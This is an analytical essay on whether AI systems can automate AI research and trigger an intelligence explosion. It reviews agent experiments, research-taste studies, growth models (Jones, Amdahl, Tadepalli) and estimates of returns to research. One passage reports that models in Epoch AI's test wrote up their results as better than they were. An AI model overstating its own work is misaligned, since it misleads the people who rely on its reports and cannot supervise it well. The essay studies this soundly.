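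The agents worked for about 800 hours, ten times what two people would put in over a forty-hour week. But a company can buy another 800 hours of agent work whenever it likes, so this is hardly a reason to dismiss the result. It matters more that people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic also says that the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is again the problem with relying on small experiments.

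*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which AI models did much worse. Epoch AI picked a recent human invention the models had never seen, a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had to invent something that improved performance as much, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, those results would correspond to 51.5 and 50.2.

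The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, which would be a problem for anyone relying on the models to do research unsupervised. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent such methods themselves.

Agents may have done so well in one case and so badly in the other partly because the standards of comparison differed. The Claude agents competed with two people who had a week. In Epoch AI's test, the models competed with a method good enough to publish, and published methods are the ones that worked among many attempts by many people. A typical AI researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The 15% result is therefore weaker evidence that the models fall short of individual researchers, but it still suggests that today's models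 could not replace the whole field.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience with a setup called autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits and tests the training code for a small model. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the adjustments were real but the research was not yet novel. The changes that helped included tuning constants in the training algorithm and, in some cases, changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Finding a lucky seed improves the score but contributes little to research.

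Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees much the same division. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Clark's newsletter Import AI, describes coding as a major component of AI research that AI has already automated. In a discussion on Import AI, Clark was very confident that engineering would keep improving, but said there was little evidence on whether AI could contribute paradigm-shifting insights.

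### Research taste

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were better at having reasonable ideas than at deciding what to do with them. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables have drifted from what is expected. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

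The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had polled beforehand. Nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to those the reviewers themselves had started with.

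The agents went wrong at the next step. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were disappointing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote one of the original papers, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

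The agents also made little use of the good criticism they received. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. But it listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats, whereas a good researcher would have seen that some of the objections meant starting again.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers, who had their own way of answering each question, also knew an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improvement. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer also reviewed the papers unfavorably. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software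 for running the agent, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Newer models have not clearly overcome them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those that are easy to score.

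Anthropic has the most encouraging evidence about judgment. Its researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions from early 2026 when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had each propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's idea or the person's was better. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

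Anthropic points out that it deliberately chose moments when the human decision was poor, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgment than the company's researchers. In the other 36% of cases, the model failed to beat a choice already known to be a mistake. With only 129 cases, chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points either way. The judge may also have been biased, since Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because every model faced the same moments.

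A fairer test would use moments picked at random, including some where the researcher chose well. Anthropic has the records to run one. It could also use such records to train a model, by rewarding it for choosing the steps that led to progress. Another source of rewards might be AI reviewers like those in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, since an AI that could reliably tell good research from bad could train another to do good research. But both papers in that experiment were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognized a good one.

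Anthropic suspects that research taste may turn out to be like explaining jokes, which AI systems were bad at until they became good at it. It also argues that AI could achieve a lot without such taste, because most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with a really new idea only every few years.

This is plausible for making existing models cheaper and faster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that progress there could be quick, but doubt that it would be enough for broad self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. If very little of it does, an AI with mediocre taste could still outdo human researchers at most of the work that advances the field. If a lot of it does, AI may become superhuman at nearly every task in the laboratory while people continue to decide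 what the laboratory works on.

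## The feedback loop and its diminishing returns

The second premise of Bostrom's argument is that the AI's improvements compound. But the AI will presumably make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are likely to be harder, even as it becomes a better researcher. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses this as a ratio:

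rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the design effort. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it, and from then on the effort grows as the system becomes more capable.

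This ratio is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition. If progress slows while everyone works as hard as before, recalcitrance must have risen. The ratio yields predictions only when combined with a claim about how recalcitrance changes. Suppose optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does.

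Yudkowsky calls this same unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment." In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he looks for evidence in human evolution, among other places. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a long time even though brains take a lot of energy to run, so he infers that the benefits of more brain were not falling off steeply. This is decent evidence that extra intelligence stayed useful, but weak evidence about reinvestment, since our ancestors weren't using their larger brains to design still larger ones.

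### A race between papers and copies

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The third takes eighteen, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

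Suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then requires three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. If this pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress still accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

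### The Jones model

Economists usually describe this race with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of capability takes half as much computation. R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency is rising.

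The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them have the same idea or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

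growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, their percentage improvement falls by about 29% each time efficiency doubles.

Now let AI systems do all the research, on a fixed amount of hardware. When efficiency doubles, the hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives

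growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, the "returns to research", is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, efficiency keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. If r is greater than 1, the equation has efficiency reaching infinity in a finite time. This is impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then.

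The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that R is proportional to A. The number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run, while most estimates of A concern the compute needed to train one. Forethought defends this step by arguing that training and running efficiency have improved together. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, for instance, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

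The model also treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This objection is good, and it is strongest while there are still research tasks that AI can't do at all. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the model leaves out experiments, which need hardware as well as thought.

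### Why r above 1 need not mean fast

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 11 months | 84 months |
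| 1 | Same length | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 45 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

At r = 2, the change is dramatic within two years. At r = 1.2, the process is still technically explosive, but the software takes nearly four years to become a thousand times as efficient, and the equation would take about seven and a half years to reach infinity.

For a long time it would also be hard to tell which kind of process was under way. After two years, efficiency would have risen about 12-fold at r = 0.8, 16-fold at r = 1 and 23-fold at r = 1.2. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than these three figures do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model. AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up, and it can be very fast without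 being self-amplifying, for example because companies are spending much more on it.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would either level off or shoot upwards, and that only a very precise law of diminishing returns would produce a gradual rise. The Jones model gives the same result in the long run, since exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, but for the first several doublings growth looks gradual for any r between about 0.8 and 1.2. Forethought suggests that people might also keep r near 1 by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

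An r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress either. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling takes only a month because the company suddenly has so many AI researchers. With r = 0.7 and no duplicated effort, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but the process still produces a 30-fold improvement in under a year. The same gain takes over two years in the table's r = 1.2 case, which starts more slowly.

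If r stays at 0.8 but β is 1.25 instead of 0.5, ten doublings take about 148 months rather than 84, because each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

So r alone doesn't determine whether Bostrom's second premise is true. To overtake its rivals, an AI would need some finite amount of improvement, soon enough to matter. A loop that eventually fizzles could provide that if it started fast, while an explosive loop could start too slowly to do so.

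### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate it from fields where people did the research. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort. If software efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied computer chips, crop yields, medicine and the whole US economy. Their estimates give an r of about 0.32 for the economy. US productivity grew by 1.4% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by more than 5%.

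Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* and found little evidence in them about how research affects productivity. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Because that series and productivity both rise so steadily, 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out, at the usual significance level, that research effort measured this way had no effect on productivity. There may be other good reasons to think research raises productivity, but the figure of 0.32 depends on assuming that it does.

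Software is closer to what an AI researcher would be improving, and the best data on it come from chess. Volunteers have been improving Stockfish, an open-source chess program, since well before 2013, and they record how much playing strength each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings in computation. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Their best fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83. Doubling the testing sped up progress by about 31%, but doubling the program's efficiency slowed later progress by about 28%. If Stockfish did its own research under these conditions, each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last.

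The standard error is 0.15, so r could be slightly above 1. Simply dividing one growth rate by the other would have given 2.4, which is nearly three times the fitted value and well above 1. That method is inaccurate when effort and efficiency haven't both settled into steady exponential growth.

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They counted the people publishing papers in each field and combined these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

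| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | Not given | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
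| Logic (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI models, against staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |

The figure for SAT solvers, programs that look for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, is the only one clearly above 1. It also shows how rough these inputs are. Erdil and colleagues took a published remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined it with the rule that hardware doubles every two years, and concluded that the algorithms had doubled every two years too.

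Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision because it is most like today's AI, and concludes that r is probably above 1. I am less confident in either choice because the two fields give different estimates. A program that plays one game is a poor stand-in for a language model, and the vision estimate comes from a single average growth rate.

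Tadepalli's more direct estimate compares growth in the efficiency of AI models, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure pools four sources. The most relevant one tracks the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Using that source alone would raise r from 1.07 to about 1.36. When Tadepalli simulated the uncertainty in all the inputs, r was above 1 in 56% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other input. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

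Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, since efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. They also calculate how much today's models would have to help with research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. With r at 1, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would come to only 9% a point. That is an average, and the most recent points have probably raised productivity more than the early ones.

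Most of these estimates describe a whole field, whereas Bostrom's argument is about one system. Burtsev shows that the difference could matter. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone, but together they can, because each unit leads to 1.2 more. If one pulled far ahead, it would have little left to learn from the other and would have to rely on its own 0.7. A field might therefore be capable of an intelligence explosion even if no single project in it is.

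### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely, meaning that self-improving AI probably won't quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim that anything will grow exponentially or faster for a long time is extraordinary, and that defenders of the hypothesis haven't supplied the correspondingly strong evidence it needs.

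The main argument for diminishing returns is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Spending on drug and agricultural research has bought less and less. Computer chips are a more striking case because they are the standard example of rapid progress. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling chip capacity only by putting far more people and money into research. According to a forum *Summary* of the same paper, even a small decline in research productivity would matter because it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

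Forethought gives the usual reply, which is that the supply of labor also grows when research is automated. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, but an AI that makes itself twice as efficient gets twice as many researchers on the same hardware, and these can offset the growing difficulty. Both effects compound, so the larger one eventually dominates. If research productivity falls by 5% per cycle, each researcher achieves less than 1% as much after a hundred cycles as at the start. But if the number of researchers also grows by 10% per cycle, total progress per cycle is by then about 80 times what it was at the start. If productivity instead falls by 10% per cycle, total progress per cycle drops to about a third of its starting level.

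The chip figures show that steep diminishing returns are compatible with a high r. If progress held steady while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. Dividing growth rates may well exaggerate r, as it did for chess, and critics cited by Erdil and colleagues say that the chip results depend heavily on whose research one counts. But r would still be comfortably above 1 if its true value were a third of this estimate.

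I don't think Thorstad's examples count strongly against an explosion. They show that β is greater than zero, which the Jones model already assumes, but the argument against an explosion needs β to be greater than λ. The complaint about evidence is much stronger. Chalmers assumed that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance would not rise too quickly. Most estimates that could support these assumptions have ranges that include 1, and nearly all the underlying data come from people working under conditions very unlike automated research.

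Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a singularity. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that answers recent philosophical critics, defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This is much easier to believe than the version Thorstad rejects. A process with r = 0.7 and a fast start could meet the weaker definition but fizzle out long before meeting the stronger one.

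### Ceilings

The Jones model has no upper limit on efficiency, but real software does. Forethought notes that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. Signals also take time to cross a chip. As software approaches limits like these, r has to fall, and an explosion that had begun would fizzle out.

Some parts of an AI system are already close to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a piece of low-level code that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, no improvement to the code can make it more than twice as fast. Parts that AI can't improve also limit the gains from improving the rest. Suppose a training run spends 90% of its computation on a process that AI can improve without limit and 10% on one that it can't improve at all. The run will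 still need at least a tenth of its original computation. An AI that excels at optimizing code could therefore produce a spurt of progress and then stall, unless it also learned to improve the remaining part.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove exactly where a limit lies. Neural networks do most of their computation by multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, that it is exactly 9/4. The proof implies that no method can multiply very large matrices in fundamentally fewer than about n^2.25 steps.

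We can infer very little from this bound about how efficient training can become. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, and leaves out the fixed overhead of each method. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a thousand times as large as n^2.25. Developers have still used something close to the ordinary method, because the methods with the best exponents have had overheads too large for them to be faster at practical sizes. The bound is therefore far from what limits training now. It also applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, while neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding and their designers can choose matrices that are mostly zeros.

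More importantly, the bound applies to the computation needed for one matrix multiplication and doesn't determine how many multiplications a developer needs. A better design might learn the same things from a tenth of the text, or with a network a tenth of the size. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That is more than nine doublings in speed, none of which required a better exponent for matrix multiplication.

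Some past gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If much of the 700-fold improvement came from steps like these, r for the next 700-fold improvement could be lower than any estimate based on the last one.

Burtsev's model puts a ceiling on how far a system can progress with its current approach. As the system nears that ceiling, the difficulty of further progress grows without bound, but the help it gets from its own improvements does not, so self-amplification always stops before the ceiling. A new approach can raise the ceiling. An AI that could only refine the existing approach would therefore improve rapidly for a while and then level off, while one that could invent new approaches might start the process again. The evidence so far is that AI is much better at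 refining existing approaches than at inventing new ones.

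## When people still do part of the research

The Jones model gives its most dramatic results when AI systems do all the research. People still choose most research directions and judge the results, so an AI that took over everything else might speed up research much less than its share of the work suggests.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on writing code, running experiments and fixing crashes, and 20 on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI did the 80 days' work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it would be five times as fast. If AI could do 95 days' work instantly, the project would take five days and be 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

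speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI automates a fraction p of the work, the research as a whole can't go more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast, however fast the AI is. If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating 80% of the work makes the whole 3.6 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 6.9 times as fast.

The last few percent of the work to be automated matter most. Automating the first 80% raises the limit on research speed from 1 to 5 times the original, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from 20 to 100 times. So AI could take over most of the work with fairly disappointing results, and research could then speed up abruptly as the last human jobs disappeared. Bostrom's crossover, the point at which the system supplies most of the design effort, might pass without much happening.

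### Replacing one kind of work with another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but a laboratory with very cheap AI labor could change the mix. It could have agents try all twenty ideas instead of having a scientist spend a week choosing the best one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) says that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

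Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5 and the price of AI work falls 10% relative to that of human work, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about 5% more AI work relative to human work.

Tadepalli builds a model of AI research around this idea. It separates capability, the share α (alpha) of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Let L be the number of human researchers, and X the amount of AI labor, counted in equivalent researchers. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, total research effort is

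R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As AI labor becomes unlimited, this approaches a ceiling of

L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 2,170 |

With σ near 0, an AI that can do 80% of the tasks could raise research effort at most fivefold, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it could raise research effort 62-fold. That value comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. How much partial automation helps therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has estimated for AI research.

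When σ is 0.83, the ceiling for an AI that can do 80% of the tasks is about 13,000. It is hard to believe that a laboratory could do the work of 13,000 laboratories while its staff still did a fifth of the tasks. More likely, σ falls as AI labor becomes very abundant. A laboratory that can try all twenty ideas has less need to choose well among them, but trying twenty million would do little to make up for not knowing what the experiments are for. The model keeps σ constant, so its largest ceilings are probably too high.

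Even with a ceiling of 62, progress would speed up by much less than 62-fold. With AI labor worth 99 times the human staff, research effort rises only about 32-fold. Researchers also duplicate one another's work. If extra effort helped AI research as little as it helped the chess program Stockfish, a 62-fold increase in effort would make progress about five times as fast.

The nearest public figure to α comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that 26% became instant and the rest stayed the same, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times.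 Yet Davidson (2026), discussing METR's October assessment of Anthropic in *Updates from METR report*, puts the speed-up from AI labor at roughly twofold.

Both figures can be right. Claude may save people a lot of time on tasks it doesn't lead, which a simple division into human and AI tasks doesn't count. Laboratories may also be changing their mix of work, since at σ = 0.61 the ceiling for 26% is about 2.2. But reaching that ceiling would take unlimited AI labor, so help with human-led tasks probably explains more of the difference.

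### Two conditions for an explosion

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Suppose the available compute supplies AI labor equal to nine times the human staff, and σ is 0.61. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, research effort is 9.2 times what people could manage alone. Raising the share to 95% increases research effort only to 10 times the human level, because the same AI labor is spread over more tasks. Greater efficiency would supply more AI labor, but if AI could still do only 80% of the tasks, research effort would never exceed 62 times the human level.

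Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research. The efficiency return corresponds to r in the Jones model, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

In the model, people always do some of the tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the share of tasks that only people can do by about 2.5, so it might fall from 20% to 8% and then to about 3%. The drop from 20% to 8% alone would raise the ceiling about 11-fold.

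To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli measures how fast α is rising, using METR's time horizons as a substitute for a list of automated tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and fits a curve to the times people took on METR's tasks, weighted so that longer tasks count for more hours of work. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that an earlier study attributes to better software, since an explosion in this sense has to happen on fixed hardware.

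| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both conditions | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Too little efficiency alone prevents an explosion in 37% of the simulations, too little capability alone in 7%, and both together in another 7%. The 49% is the share of simulations that produce an explosion when the inputs vary across the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one.

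The capability return is less certain than it looks. Only 96 of METR's tasks had suitable human times, and the curve was fitted to the 15 that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the estimate now depends on extending the curve beyond its data. If the curve were fitted to tasks longer than one hour instead, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return would fall to about 1.4. Keeping the original curve but setting σ to 0 would give a return of about 1.3. With both changes, the return would be about 0.5, well below the level needed for an explosion.

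Tadepalli uses a horizon doubling time of 131 days, but more recent data suggest a shorter one. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months (about 110 days), which would raise the capability return to about 4.1 if nothing else changed.

A bigger difficulty is that task length is only part of what makes research hard for AI. A researcher can choose a bad direction in five minutes. If a tenth of research consists of judgments that longer horizons don't help with, α would stop at 0.9. The ceiling would stay at 10 if the tasks had to come in fixed proportions, or about 370 at σ = 0.61. That could still be a large speed-up, but not a self-sustaining one.

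The model also leaves out experimental compute and training compute. A shortage of either could stop an explosion even if the model's two conditions held.

The model leaves out a factor that would favor an explosion. It treats an AI that chose research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task, equivalent to many ordinary researchers. That is close to the assumption Tadepalli set out to avoid. Bostrom's argument is about an AI with superhuman skill, and the model may not fully account for what such skill would be worth.

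### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall on the parts of an AI system that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration before the stall a "growth spurt". In their example, the computing costs of two processes add together, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two start out equally efficient, and AI can improve only A₂. The first doubling of A₂ raises overall efficiency by a third, but the fifth raises it by about 3%. Overall efficiency never reaches twice its starting level, however many times A₂ doubles.

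Amdahl's law also applies to the computation an AI system uses, not just the hours its developers work. The feedback loop makes the result harder to recognize. Early in the spurt, improvements to A₂ may make the AI better at finding further improvements to A₂, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may hold. From outside, this would look just like the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

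Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where improvements take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new architectures, which take many resources to test. If AI later became good at designing them, progress could speed up a second time. An AI that can keep switching to whichever component is holding the others back therefore supports Bostrom's argument better than one that greatly improves a single component.

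### Picking the low apples

Tasks such as fixing crashed jobs recur in every project, so automating them saves time on each one, whereas a given improvement to an algorithm can be found only once. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, and people to slower pickers who can reach the whole tree.

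Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the spending on people, and y the spending on robots. People and robots find apples at rates a and b. The share of apples left on the tree is then

q · e^(−ax − by) + (1 − q) · e^(−ax)

Both people and robots reduce the first term, which covers the low apples. Only people reduce the second.

Suppose $1 million of human work finds 63% of the possible improvements to an algorithm. Agents can find at most 60% of the improvements, but they find those four times as fast per dollar. With a budget of $250,000, agents find 38% of all the improvements and people find 22%. With $2 million, agents find 60% and people find 86%. A company that has already spent $1 million on agents would find only about one percentage point more of the improvements by spending another million on them.

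The company does best by using agents first and switching to people when a dollar spent on either would achieve the same. In this example, that happens after it has spent about $376,000 on agents. By then they have done work that would have cost about $629,000 if people had done it, saving roughly $250,000. But people then make progress at the same percentage rate as before, so the agents give the company a head start without permanently speeding it up. The next big gain comes when a new model can reach higher branches. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated the reach of agents at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another.

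METR (2026) looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through an estimated 1,650 hours of work worth about $250,000. Each recent 1% improvement had cost roughly $2,500 in human labor. METR gave agents budgets of up to $10,000 each and started them from a record set in March.

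Most of the agents' gains came early. Claude Opus 4.8 ended with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR calculated that Opus 4.8 did as well as people would have done for the same money at a budget of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 at $2,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise. The contest's maintainer liked a few of the newer models' ideas but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

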